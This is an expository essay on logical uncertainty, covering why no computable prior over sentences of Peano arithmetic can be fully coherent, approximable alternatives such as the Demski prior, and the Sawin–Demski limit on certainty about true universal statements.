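# Computable Priors over Mathematical Sentences: Coherence, Trollability and the Cost in Calibration

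## Probabilities for mathematical sentences: the concepts needed

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical sentence whose truth or provability the axioms already determine but the person considering it has not worked out. A far digit of π is the usual example. The digit in decimal place 10^100 is fixed, and known procedures would produce it, but nobody has the computing power to run them that far. Most people would give about a one in ten chance that the digit is a 7. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, adds an example from number theory. Before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, this is roughly 1 in 230, and noticing that the number is odd doubles that probability.

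Doubt about a mathematical sentence differs from doubt about the physical world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, and thinking cannot reveal how the coin landed. Or the observer may know everything about the machine except the result of a long calculation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. In that case the observer can find the answer by thinking alone, and their beliefs should change as they work towards it.

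### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a digit of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must get probability 0. Either way, the reasoner can't assign φ a probability of 1/10. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this requirement that a reasoner already be certain of every logical consequence of what they accept.

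Shalizi (2021) argues in *Bayesianism in Math* that the difficulty comes from the mathematics of probability itself. In the standard theory, a probability measures a set of possible worlds, and for mathematical sentences the worlds would have to be something like models, structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1. A sentence R that the axioms leave open holds in some models and fails in others, so its probability can lie between 0 and 1. A newly proved theorem T cannot change that probability, since P(R given T) = P(R and T)/P(T) = P(R)/1 = P(R). Shalizi concludes that a Bayesian reasoner has no need to do mathematics at all and is a very bad formal picture of a mathematician. This conclusion is right for probabilities over models. It leaves open whether numbers that obey weaker rules could represent uncertainty about mathematics, and most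 work on logical uncertainty has taken that approach.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) gives the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The Dutch book argument, the usual defence of the probability rules, has the same problem. It holds that anyone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose for certain. Suppose someone sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and make 90 cents without risk. Not knowing a logical fact is enough to make someone exploitable in this sense, so the argument sets too high a standard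 for any reasoner with limited time.

Hacking relaxed the rule so that the inequality between the probabilities of A and B applies only once someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when anyone would want them.

### Theorems, undecidable sentences and completions

The next definitions depend on a choice of axioms. The usual example in this literature is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there exists" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. A theorem is a sentence that PA proves, such as "there are infinitely many primes". A refutable sentence is one whose negation PA proves, such as "1 + 1 = 3". A sentence is undecidable if PA proves neither it nor its negation. Gödel showed in 1931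 that such sentences exist. Assuming that PA proves nothing false, the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "PA is consistent" is one of them.

PA proves or refutes any claim about a particular digit of π, because a finite calculation decides it. PA might not decide Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, a finite check can confirm a counterexample, so PA refutes it. If it is true, PA may prove it or leave it undecided, and nobody knows which.

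A completion is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. A completion of PA also contains PA's axioms, and it amounts to a set of answers to every question expressible in the language of arithmetic. Every completion of PA contains all of PA's theorems and none of the sentences PA refutes. Each undecidable sentence is in some completions but not others.

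### Two grades of coherence

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, states the rules that tie probabilities to a logic as follows, for any sentences A and B:

- P(A) = 0 if A is refutable.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Other familiar rules follow. For example, replacing B with "not A" in the last line gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1, because "A or not A" is provable and has probability 1, while "A and not A" is refutable and has probability 0. An assignment that obeys all four rules is coherent. According to a theorem that Yuan tentatively credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, the coherent assignments that give PA's axioms probability 1 are exactly those that arise from spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of PA, or equivalently over its completions, and letting P(A) be the total weight of those in which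 A is true.

What the four rules require depends on what "provable", "refutable" and "implies" mean. Under full coherence, these terms are relative to PA, so every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0, which is logical omniscience again. Under propositional coherence, they are relative only to "and", "or" and "not", the connectives that truth tables can handle. To apply propositional coherence, one breaks a sentence down at its connectives until only units without outer connectives remain. A simple equation such as "1 + 1 = 2" is a unit, and so is any sentence that begins with "for all" or "there exists", whatever structure follows the quantifier. The truth-table method treats each unit as a bare letter that could be true or false.

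An example from Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, separates the two grades. "For all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" differ only in the choice of a letter, and both are truths of logic. To the propositional check they are two unrelated units, so it admits four combinations of truth values where first-order logic admits one:

| "For all x, x = x" | "For all y, y = y" | Truth tables | First-order logic | A possible weighting |
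|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | admit | admits | 0.25 |
| true | false | admit | excludes | 0.25 |
| false | true | admit | excludes | 0.25 |
| false | false | admit | excludes | 0.25 |

The weighting in the last column is propositionally coherent, even though it gives each sentence probability 0.5 and gives 0.25 to the absurd combination in which the first is true and the second false. The last three rows are contradictory cases, meaning combinations that pass the propositional check although PA, or logic alone, refutes them. Propositional coherence even allows "1 + 1 = 2" to have probability 0.5.

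Under the weaker standard, a reasoner can still learn the logical links it lacks. Suppose it accepts the sentence "for all x, x = x if and only if for all y, y = y". Truth tables cover the connective "if and only if", so this rules out the two middle rows, where the two sentences have different truth values, and the probabilities of the other two rows rescale to 0.5 each. Each sentence still has probability 0.5, but both must now have the same truth value, so a proof of either raises both to 1. First-order logic supplies this equivalence from the start, while under the weaker standard the reasoner has to learn it separately.

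Checking whether a finite set of sentences is propositionally consistent always finishes. If the sentences are built from n units, their truth table has 2^n rows, and the set is consistent if at least one row makes every sentence true. With 20 units, the table has 1,048,576 rows. No such bound exists for checking consistency with PA.

### Computable and approximable

A probability assignment is computable if some program, given any sentence and any margin of error, returns a number within that margin of the sentence's assigned probability. It is approximable if some program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to that probability, with no guarantee at any point of how close they are. Some papers, including *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), call approximable assignments limit-computable.

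The halting problem shows the gap between approximating a value in the limit and computing it to a known accuracy. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose the sentence "program p halts" has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A program can approximate this value by running p, printing 0 until p halts and 1 from then on. The estimates change at most once and always end at the right value. Yet someone who has read a million zeros cannot tell from them whether a 1 will ever appear. No program can compute the value to within 0.4 for every p, because such a program would distinguish 0 from 1 and so solve the halting problem.

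The same is true of provability. A machine can list all proofs from the axioms, so every theorem eventually appears, but Demski recalls the standard result that no general procedure recognises the sentences that never will. Consistency raises the same problem, because a search for a contradiction ends after finitely many steps if the axioms are inconsistent but goes on forever if they are consistent. A prior that depends on such a search may therefore be approximable and still give no usable number at any given time.

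### Updating, calibration and log-loss

A prior is a probability assignment held before the evidence comes in, and a Bayesian update replaces P(A) with P(A given E) = P(A and E)/P(E) once the reasoner learns E. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of "not A":

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(E given A) / P(E given not A)

In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height h and the two radii r and R, and is 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend points out that for h = 0 the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1, so the probability that it passes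 if it is wrong is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that the formula is right by 1/0.2 = 5, from 1:1 to 5:1, which corresponds to a probability of 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

A logically omniscient reasoner could not go through these steps, since it would have known from the start whether the formula was right. Shalizi complains that Corfield gives up omniscience in his book on the subject without saying what should replace standard probability theory. The complaint is fair, but these particular numbers meet the weaker standard of propositional coherence. We can show this by treating "the formula is right" and "it passes the test" as two units and giving a weight of 0.5 to right-and-passes, 0.1 to wrong-and-passes and 0.4 to wrong-and-fails.

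In odds form, successive updates multiply. Ten pieces of evidence that each halve the odds take a belief from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 1,024, a probability of less than a tenth of a per cent. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore require a positive probability for every sentence that is possibly true, a condition called non-dogmatism. Updates on theorems need only weak non-dogmatism, which means that no theorem has probability zero, because updating on a theorem with probability zero would mean dividing by zero.

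Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a reasoner gives to sentences and how often those sentences are true. For example, about nine in ten of the sentences to which a calibrated reasoner gives probability 0.9 are true. A reasoner can be calibrated without knowing much. If about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s, a reasoner that gives 0.1 to every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" is calibrated on those claims.

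Log-loss penalizes each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability that the reasoner gave to the truth. In base 2, the penalty is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 10 for a probability of 1/1,024, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The model for a prior that can learn almost anything comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict sequences of zeros and ones. His method feeds random bits as a program to a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer when given the right program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million, so sequences with short programs get most of the weight. The main attraction of M is that it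 dominates every computable probability distribution P over sequences, meaning that for each P there is a constant α > 0 such that M(x) > αP(x) for every x. M's total log-loss therefore never exceeds P's by more than log(1/α), however long the sequence; if α is 1/1,024, that is ten bits. However, M is approximable but not computable. One can run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far, and the sum climbs towards M(x), but the halting problem prevents anyone from knowing how many programs have yet to print x.

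Mathematical sentences constrain one another, unlike the bits of an arbitrary sequence, so a prior over them has to take some account of those constraints. No computable prior can respect all the constraints that PA imposes. If a computable, weakly non-dogmatic prior respects only the propositional constraints and updates directly on the truth of the sentences it is shown, a person who chooses which theorems to show it can push its probabilities up and down without limit. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that resists this manipulation, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The questions are how such a prior is possible and how far its probabilities can be trusted when it gives some weight to cases that are in fact contradictory.

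## Why a computable prior cannot be fully coherent

A fully coherent prior must give 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every refutable sentence, but it may give an undecidable sentence any value, including 0 or 1. Computing such a prior would therefore not require separating theorems from undecidable sentences. This is why a computable, fully coherent prior is not ruled out merely because no program can decide which sentences are theorems. Ruling it out requires the stronger fact that no program that always halts can accept every theorem of PA and reject every refutable sentence, which logicians call recursive inseparability.

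### Recursive inseparability

The theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are recursively inseparable, which means that no program that always halts outputs "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. This holds even if the program may output either answer for undecidable sentences. The proof assumes only that PA is consistent.

Suppose some program D did separate them. Then one could write another program, C, that does the opposite of whatever D answers about it:

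1. C obtains a copy of its own code, which a standard programming trick makes possible, and uses it to write out the sentence G, "C prints 1".
2. C runs D on G and waits for the answer, which must come because D always halts.
3. If D answers "yes", C prints 0 and stops. If D answers "no", C prints 1 and stops.

In both cases C finishes after finitely many steps, and PA can verify any finite calculation. If D answers "yes", PA proves that C prints 0 and therefore refutes G, so D should have answered "no". If D answers "no", PA proves that C prints 1, which makes G a theorem, so D should have answered "yes". D gets G wrong either way, so no such program exists.

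G is not undecidable, since PA settles it by working through C's calculation. D's freedom on undecidable sentences is therefore no help.

### From the prior to the program

Suppose a computable prior P were fully coherent. Then a program could use P to separate theorems from refutable sentences. Given a sentence s, it would compute P(s) to within 1/4 and answer "yes" if the estimate exceeds 1/2 and "no" otherwise. A theorem has probability 1, so its estimate is at least 3/4 and the answer is "yes". A refutable sentence has probability 0, so its estimate is at most 1/4 and the answer is "no". The program always halts because P is computable. But no program that always halts can separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no such P exists.

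The argument uses only a small part of full coherence. No computable prior can give every theorem at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence at most 0.4, because computing its probabilities to within 0.05 would again separate theorems from refutable sentences. The same holds for any fixed gap. If a computable prior satisfies P(s) + P(not s) = 1, it must therefore give some theorem a probability below 0.6. Otherwise every refutable sentence would get at most 0.4, since its negation is a theorem, and we have just shown that this is impossible.

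A computable assignment can separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes if the gap between their values is allowed to shrink. With all proofs listed in order, one such assignment gives a sentence s the value 1/2 + 1/2^(n+1) if the nth proof is the first to prove it, 1/2 − 1/2^(n+1) if the nth proof is the first to refute it, and 1/2 if no proof does either. This assignment is computable because checking the first ten proofs is enough to find any value to within 1/1000. But for most sentences the value is so close to 1/2 that nobody could detect the difference without finding the proof. The assignment also breaks other rules of probability, since even a truth-table tautology gets less than 1.

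### Completions of PA have total probability zero

A computable prior that is not fully coherent still cannot reserve even a small part of its weight, say one part in a million, for the cases that are consistent with PA.

If we list all the sentences of arithmetic, an infinite sequence of "true" and "false" assigns an answer to each one. Each completion of PA is such a sequence. A probability measure over these sequences is computable if a program can approximate the probability of any finite set of answers to any requested accuracy. A computable prior that respects propositional logic determines such a measure, but the argument also allows measures that give weight to sequences that violate propositional logic.

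The correct answer for a sentence is "true" if PA proves it and "false" if PA refutes it. If every correct answer had a probability of at least 0.6, the measure would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no computable measure can do. So PA settles some sentence whose correct answer has a probability below 0.6. If that probability is positive, conditioning on the correct answer gives another computable measure, and the same reasoning produces another sentence whose correct answer has a conditional probability below 0.6. After n rounds, the probability that all n answers are correct is below 0.6^n. If a correct answer has probability zero at some round, the probability that all the answers are correct is already zero. Every completion of PA answers all these sentences correctly, so the total probability of the completions is below 0.6^n for every n and is therefore zero.

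Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, give an earlier argument of this kind about priors over sequences of observations, such as coin tosses. They credit Hilary Putnam with the idea of using a diagonal argument against such priors. For any computable prior and any whole number k, they construct a computable sequence whose next term always has probability below 1/2 + 1/k given the earlier terms. The whole sequence therefore gets probability zero. This sequence depends on the prior, and a different prior might predict it well, whereas the completions of PA are a single fixed set to which every computable measure assigns probability zero.

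Random guessing does not get around the result. A program fed random bits may run forever on some inputs without answering, so it need not define a computable measure, and the case needs its own proof. Suppose such a program printed a completion of PA with positive probability. By Lebesgue's density theorem, there is a finite string of opening bits after which the probability of success exceeds 0.9. We fix those bits and decide each sentence s by a vote, running the program on all continuations in parallel until continuations with a total weight of 0.4 have given the same answer. This must happen, since more than 0.9 of the weight answers s one way or the other. If s is a theorem, only failed runs can output "false", and they have a weight below 0.1, so the vote comes out "true". Likewise, it comes out "false" if s is refutable. The vote would therefore computably separate the theorems from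 the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the program has zero probability of printing a completion of PA, although random guessing can get any finite number of answers right with positive probability.

*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) calls a class "negligible" if no such program has a positive chance of producing a member of it, and identifies the completions of PA as the first known example. Logicians usually credit this result to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's 1972 work. The completions also have a stronger property, depth, which means roughly that even their long initial segments are hard to produce with random bits.

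A lemma in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that a prior spread over many completions is no easier to compute than a single completion. Under a fully coherent prior, any sequence of answers whose every initial segment has positive probability is a completion. A machine with access to the prior's values could therefore write out a completion by going down the list of sentences and choosing, at each one, an answer that keeps the probability positive. Conversely, any completion is already a fully coherent prior, with 1 for the sentences in it and 0 for the rest, so finding some fully coherent prior is exactly as hard as finding some completion. A theorem that Dana Scott proved in 1962, restated in *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016), indicates how hard that is. A machine supplied with any completion of PA can find an infinite path through any infinite tree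 that is described by a program and has at most two branches at each fork. For some of these trees, no unaided program can find such a path.

### What can give way

A prior can drop certainty in theorems, exact computability, or part of the logic.

It is easy to give theorems probability 1 eventually if they need not have it from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a trivial method that gives every sentence probability 0, lists all proofs, and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. The values are computable at every stage, and in the limit exactly the theorems have probability 1. But the method provides no information about a sentence until its proof appears. It also leaves an undecidable sentence and its negation at 0 forever, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Assigning sensible probabilities before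 the proofs appear is the hard part, and dropping the requirement of certainty at the start does not by itself provide a way to do it.

A prior can be fully coherent if it does not have to be exactly computable. For example, a program can approximate a completion of PA in stages. At stage n, it goes down the list of sentences and accepts each one unless the first n proofs contain a contradiction between it, PA and the sentences accepted so far, in which case it accepts the negation. As n grows, the verdict on each sentence changes only finitely often, and the final verdicts form a completion, but there is no general way to tell when a verdict is final. Jockusch and Soare (1972) credit Scott and Tennenbaum with showing that some completion of PA is exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem, but that none is exactly as hard as any set that is easier than the halting problem and whose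 members a program can list.

A single completion makes a poor prior because it assigns probability 0 or 1 to every undecidable sentence from the start. The Demski prior spreads its weight over many completions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* states that it is also coherent and approximable.

A fully coherent prior allows only the least informative kind of approximation, in which estimates can move both up and down and need not bound the true probability. The estimates for Solomonoff's M only rise, so each one is a lower bound. A fully coherent prior cannot have such estimates for every sentence. Since P(s) = 1 − P(not s), a lower bound on the probability of "not s" gives an upper bound on the probability of s. A program with rising estimates for every sentence could therefore run the estimates for s and "not s" together until the two bounds on P(s) were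 as close as required. The prior would then be computable, which is impossible. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* includes this result and the corresponding one for estimates that only fall.

The remaining option is to respect less logic, such as only first-order logic. The prior would then assign probability 1 to every purely logical truth and would have to learn the axioms of arithmetic. Some priors that respect first-order logic are computable. One assigns 1 to every sentence that holds in a world with a single object and 0 to every other sentence. It is computable because "for all" and "there exists" have only one case to check. But it also assigns probability 0 to the claim that 0 and 1 are different numbers, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability.

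Every computable prior P that respects first-order logic assigns probability 0 to some theorem of PA. Let Q be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA that has only seven axioms but can verify finite calculations. The inseparability proof uses only this ability of PA, so it also works for Q. If P(Q) were positive, P(s given Q) would be a computable function equal to 1 for every sentence s that Q proves and 0 for every s that Q refutes, which inseparability rules out. Hence P(Q) = 0. Since Q is a theorem of PA, the prior is not weakly non-dogmatic and cannot be updated on Q.

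Propositional logic avoids this problem because a truth table decides whether one sentence follows from finitely many others. A computable propositional prior can therefore give positive probability to any finite set of axioms, condition on them and remain computable. This also works for sentences with quantifiers. In some textbook systems, PA and the laws of first-order logic together form one infinite list of axioms that a program can write out, and every theorem follows from finitely many entries by truth tables alone. A propositional prior can be conditioned on the first thousand entries, or the first million, but not on the whole list, because the sequences that satisfy every entry are the completions of PA, which have total probability zero. So the probability that the first n entries are all true must fall towards zero as n grows, which affects the prior's log-loss. *An Untrollable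 Mathematician* uses a prior of this kind, built by Demski's construction with only the propositional check.

### Certainty about universal statements

An approximable prior can be fully coherent, and we might also want it to learn from examples. For example, every even number checked so far agrees with Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it seems reasonable that confidence in it should approach certainty as more numbers are checked.

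A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, R(n)", where a program can check R(n) for any given n. A single counterexample refutes it. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, and so is "PA is consistent", which states that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that R(n, m)". An example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two. No finite check can refute a Π2 sentence, because a suitable m might be larger than any checked so far.

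Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that certainty about the true Π1 sentences comes at a price. They worked at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, which released their report the following year. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) states that convergence to certainty on true Π1 sentences, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 sentences. The following conditions are enough for a slightly stronger conclusion:

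- A program computes a series of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with fractions as values, and for every sentence s the values Pₙ(s) converge to a limit P(s).
- The limit P is coherent relative to PA. The individual assignments Pₙ need not be.
- P(s) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence s.

Some true Π2 sentence then has a limiting probability of exactly 0. We can construct such a sentence, S, with the trick that gave program C its own code. S is a statement about its own estimates: "for every k and every N, there is an n greater than N such that Pₙ(S) is below 1/k". That is, the estimates for S keep dropping below every positive bound. S is a Π2 sentence, and because the estimates converge, it is true exactly when P(S) = 0.

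Suppose S is false. Then for some particular k and N, every estimate after the Nth is at least 1/k. That claim about k and N is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1. It implies "not S", so a coherent P must also give "not S" probability 1 and S probability 0. But if P(S) = 0, then S is true. This is a contradiction, so S is true and its limiting probability is 0. S is also short, little longer than the program that computes the estimates.

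The argument concerns one contrived sentence, S, and gives no reason to think that such a prior would assign probability 0 to the twin prime conjecture. Still, no later update could correct the 0 that the prior assigns to S.

In 1964 Haim Gaifman introduced a stronger condition on learning from examples. It requires the probability of "for every n, φ(n)" to equal the limit, as N grows, of the probability that φ holds for all numbers up to N. Suppose a coherent prior meets this condition and is certain of simple calculations. It is then certain of every true Π1 sentence, since it is certain of all the instances. By coherence it is also certain of every true sentence of the form "there is an n such that for every m, R(n, m)", since a true Π1 sentence implies it. Applying the condition again adds another "for every" at the front, and so on through any number of quantifiers. The prior therefore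 gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so the values of this prior are not even approximable.

Gaifman and Snir accept this consequence because they are interested in uncertainty about the physical world. In their framework, all possible worlds share the same numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as how a coin lands. Hutter and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition is incompatible with giving positive probability to every sentence that has a model. For example, the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is false but holds in some non-standard models of PA, which contain objects besides the ordinary numbers. A prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition and is certain of simple calculations must give this sentence probability 0.

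Gaifman and Snir also have a theorem that looks similar to Sawin and Demski's. They construct a consistent Π2 sentence that gets probability 0 from every prior whose values on simple empirical sentences are definable in arithmetic. The sentence states that some observable property, such as a coin landing heads on the nth toss, holds for exactly those n that code true arithmetical sentences. If a definable prior gave this sentence positive probability, one could use the prior to define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The results differ because Gaifman and Snir's sentence is about observations and need not be true, while Sawin and Demski's is a true sentence of pure arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir's priors give every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1, so they cannot fail in the way Sawin and Demski found.

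## Solomonoff-style priors over logical theories and their approximation

If we number the sentences of arithmetic, a completion of PA becomes a sequence of zeros and ones, which is the kind of object Solomonoff's prior M predicts. An obvious approach is to let bit n be 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false, and to apply M. A reasoner would prove theorems, fill in their bits and use M's conditional probabilities for the remaining sentences. M could learn some patterns this way. After enough examples, for instance, it would predict that a sentence and its negation have opposite bits, because this pattern is computable.

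Demski has two objections to this approach. The first is that nothing in M reflects that the bits stand for sentences. After an update on the bit for A being 1, M still leaves some probability that the bit for "not A" is also 1, and it does not raise the probability of A's consequences to 1. More data can shrink these errors but not remove them. The second is that the programs behind M print the bits in order, but a search for proofs may settle sentence 40 long before sentence 3, and it never settles sentence 3 if that sentence is undecidable.

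To handle the problem of order, Demski considers programs that print pairs of a location and a bit, such as (40, 1), in any order. A program might print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), in which case the prior could keep the earliest pair, discard the whole program, or keep the latest pair. Keeping the latest pair allows the most hypotheses, but no program can approximate the resulting prior. Discarding a program that contradicts itself is close to what Demski's own prior does with theories.

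Keeping M and conditioning on the event that the bits form a completion of PA would fail, because this event has probability zero under M and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts, can check consistency with PA and print a completion. A universal prior over such machines therefore gives the completions positive probability, which makes the conditioning possible.

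However, that prior is not approximable. This follows from a version of Putnam's diagonal argument, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) applies at every level of computability. If the prior were approximable, a machine with the halting oracle could compute its values and use Putnam's method to write a sequence that the prior gives probability zero. But the prior covers every machine with the oracle, including this one, so it must give the sequence positive probability.

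### The Demski prior

Demski's 2012 construction builds a theory at random and checks consistency at every step:

1. Start with a set of axioms, such as PA. (Demski starts with the empty set, which gives coherence relative to first-order logic alone.)
2. Draw a sentence at random, where each sentence s has a fixed sampling weight μ(s) > 0.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
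4. Return to step 2, and continue forever.

The prior probability P(s) is the probability that this process ever keeps s. For μ, Demski uses a simple grammar that picks each piece of a sentence at random. It generates a variable's number digit by digit, with probability 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. Variable 7 therefore has probability 1/121 and variable 42 has probability 1/1,331, so short sentences tend to come up sooner than long ones.

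A toy case shows how the rejections affect the probabilities. Suppose the only axiom is "A implies B", and the process draws A, "not A", B and "not B" with probability 1/4 each. If A comes first, the axiom forces B. If "not B" comes first, the axiom forces "not A". If "not A" comes first, B and "not B" are both still possible and equally likely. If B comes first, so are A and "not A". Adding up the cases gives 3/8 for A and B both true, 1/4 for B alone and 3/8 for neither. So P(A) = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8, which satisfies the coherence requirement that P(A) ≤ P(B).

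The prior is coherent in general if the process builds a completion with probability 1. For any sentence s, at least one of s and "not s" is consistent with the sentences kept so far, because a set that refuted both would be inconsistent. If s stays consistent at every step, each draw produces s with probability at least μ(s), so the probability of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − μ(s))^n, which goes to zero. If s becomes inconsistent at some step, the kept sentences imply "not s" from then on, so "not s" stays consistent and the process eventually keeps it with probability 1 by the same argument. The process never keeps both, and there are only countably many sentences, so with probability 1 it keeps exactly one of s and "not s" for every s.

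P(s) is therefore the probability that a random completion contains s, and the four rules of coherence follow. Every completion contains the theorems and no refutable sentence. If A implies B, every completion that contains A also contains B. A completion contains "A or B" exactly when it contains at least one of them, and "A and B" exactly when it contains both, so P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

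### Approximating the Demski prior

No program can carry out step 3, because consistency is undecidable. Demski's approximation replaces the exact check with a search for contradictions that gets longer over time. To estimate P(A):

1. Set a time limit t to 1, and set a "yes" counter and a "no" counter to 1.
2. Draw sentences one at a time and add each to a list. After each draw, search for a contradiction in the list for time t, and remove the new sentence if the search finds one.
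3. Stop when the list contains A or "not A", and add 1 to the "yes" or the "no" counter accordingly. If the search has rejected both, the list itself is contradictory, so abandon it without counting it.
4. Empty the list, raise t by 1 and return to step 2.

The estimate is the "yes" count divided by the sum of the two counts. The pseudocode in Demski's paper differs slightly because it ends a run as soon as it draws A, even if the check has just rejected A, and counts that run as a "yes". The steps above follow the comments beside the code, which describe the intended procedure.

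The estimate converges because, as t grows, the probability that a run gives the same answer as an ideal run approaches 1. The ideal run uses the same random draws but has a perfect consistency check. With probability 1, it settles A after finitely many draws. So for any ε > 0, some finite set of draw sequences that settle A has total probability at least 1 − ε. These sequences involve only finitely many contradictory lists, and each contradiction has a finite proof. Once t is large enough for the actual run's consistency check to find all those proofs, the run agrees with the ideal run with probability at least 1 − ε. Earlier runs may have given wrong answers, but there are only finitely many, so their share of the total goes to zero.

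The estimate has two sources of error. Sampling error is easy to control, since after 10,000 runs the standard error is at most 0.005. The error from undetected contradictions has no known bound at any finite time, because a bound would require knowing the length of the longest relevant proof of a contradiction. A search may find no contradiction in a list for a billion steps and then find one at the next step.

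Demski (2009) gave an early form of the convergence argument in a mailing-list message, *prior over assertions*. Estimates for Solomonoff's M only rise, but estimates over theories can also fall when a theory that yielded a prediction turns out to be contradictory. Demski worried at first that the estimates might never settle, but they do, because each theory can add its weight only once and lose it only once. If the thousand shortest theories carry 99 per cent of the weight, the estimate is within 0.01 of the right value once all thousand have reached their final state.

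*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* harshly criticizes priors that are only approximable, saying that "a miss here is as good as a mile". Conditional probabilities are ratios of two prior values, so they are no harder to approximate than the prior, but they too can only be approximated. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas no such rate is available here.

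Demski defends the approximation by arguing that it could behave sensibly before it converges. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find within time t, the approximation treats the sentence like an undecidable one and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. For example, the probability of "for all n, φ(n)" would tend to rise as more instances turn out true, even if a proof exists that the search has not reached. Demski says this claim cannot be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation. Convergence alone does not guarantee such behavior, as the trivial method of waiting for proofs shows.

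### Drawing programs instead of sentences

PA's induction scheme contains one axiom for every property that a formula can express, and no finite set of true arithmetical sentences implies them all. If the Demski process starts with no axioms, it has to add the scheme's instances gradually, and at every stage it might draw and keep the negation of an instance it does not yet have.

Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant developed a modified prior that can take in a whole scheme at once. The process feeds an infinite string of random bits to a universal machine and reads the output as a finite or infinite list of sentences, rather than drawing a single sentence. If the entire list is consistent with everything kept so far, the process keeps all of it. Otherwise it discards the whole list. As before, the probability of s is the probability that s ever enters the theory.

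The earlier proof of coherence still works, because for every sentence some program prints that sentence and nothing else. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) also gives a lower bound. If a k-bit program prints only s, and s is consistent with the starting axioms, then P(s) is at least 2^−k, because the first draw begins with that program with probability 2^−k. The same reasoning applies to programs that print infinite lists, so if a 500-bit program prints all the induction axioms, the induction scheme has probability at least 2^−500 even if the starting axioms don't include it. This probability is tiny but positive, and Bayesian updating can raise it.

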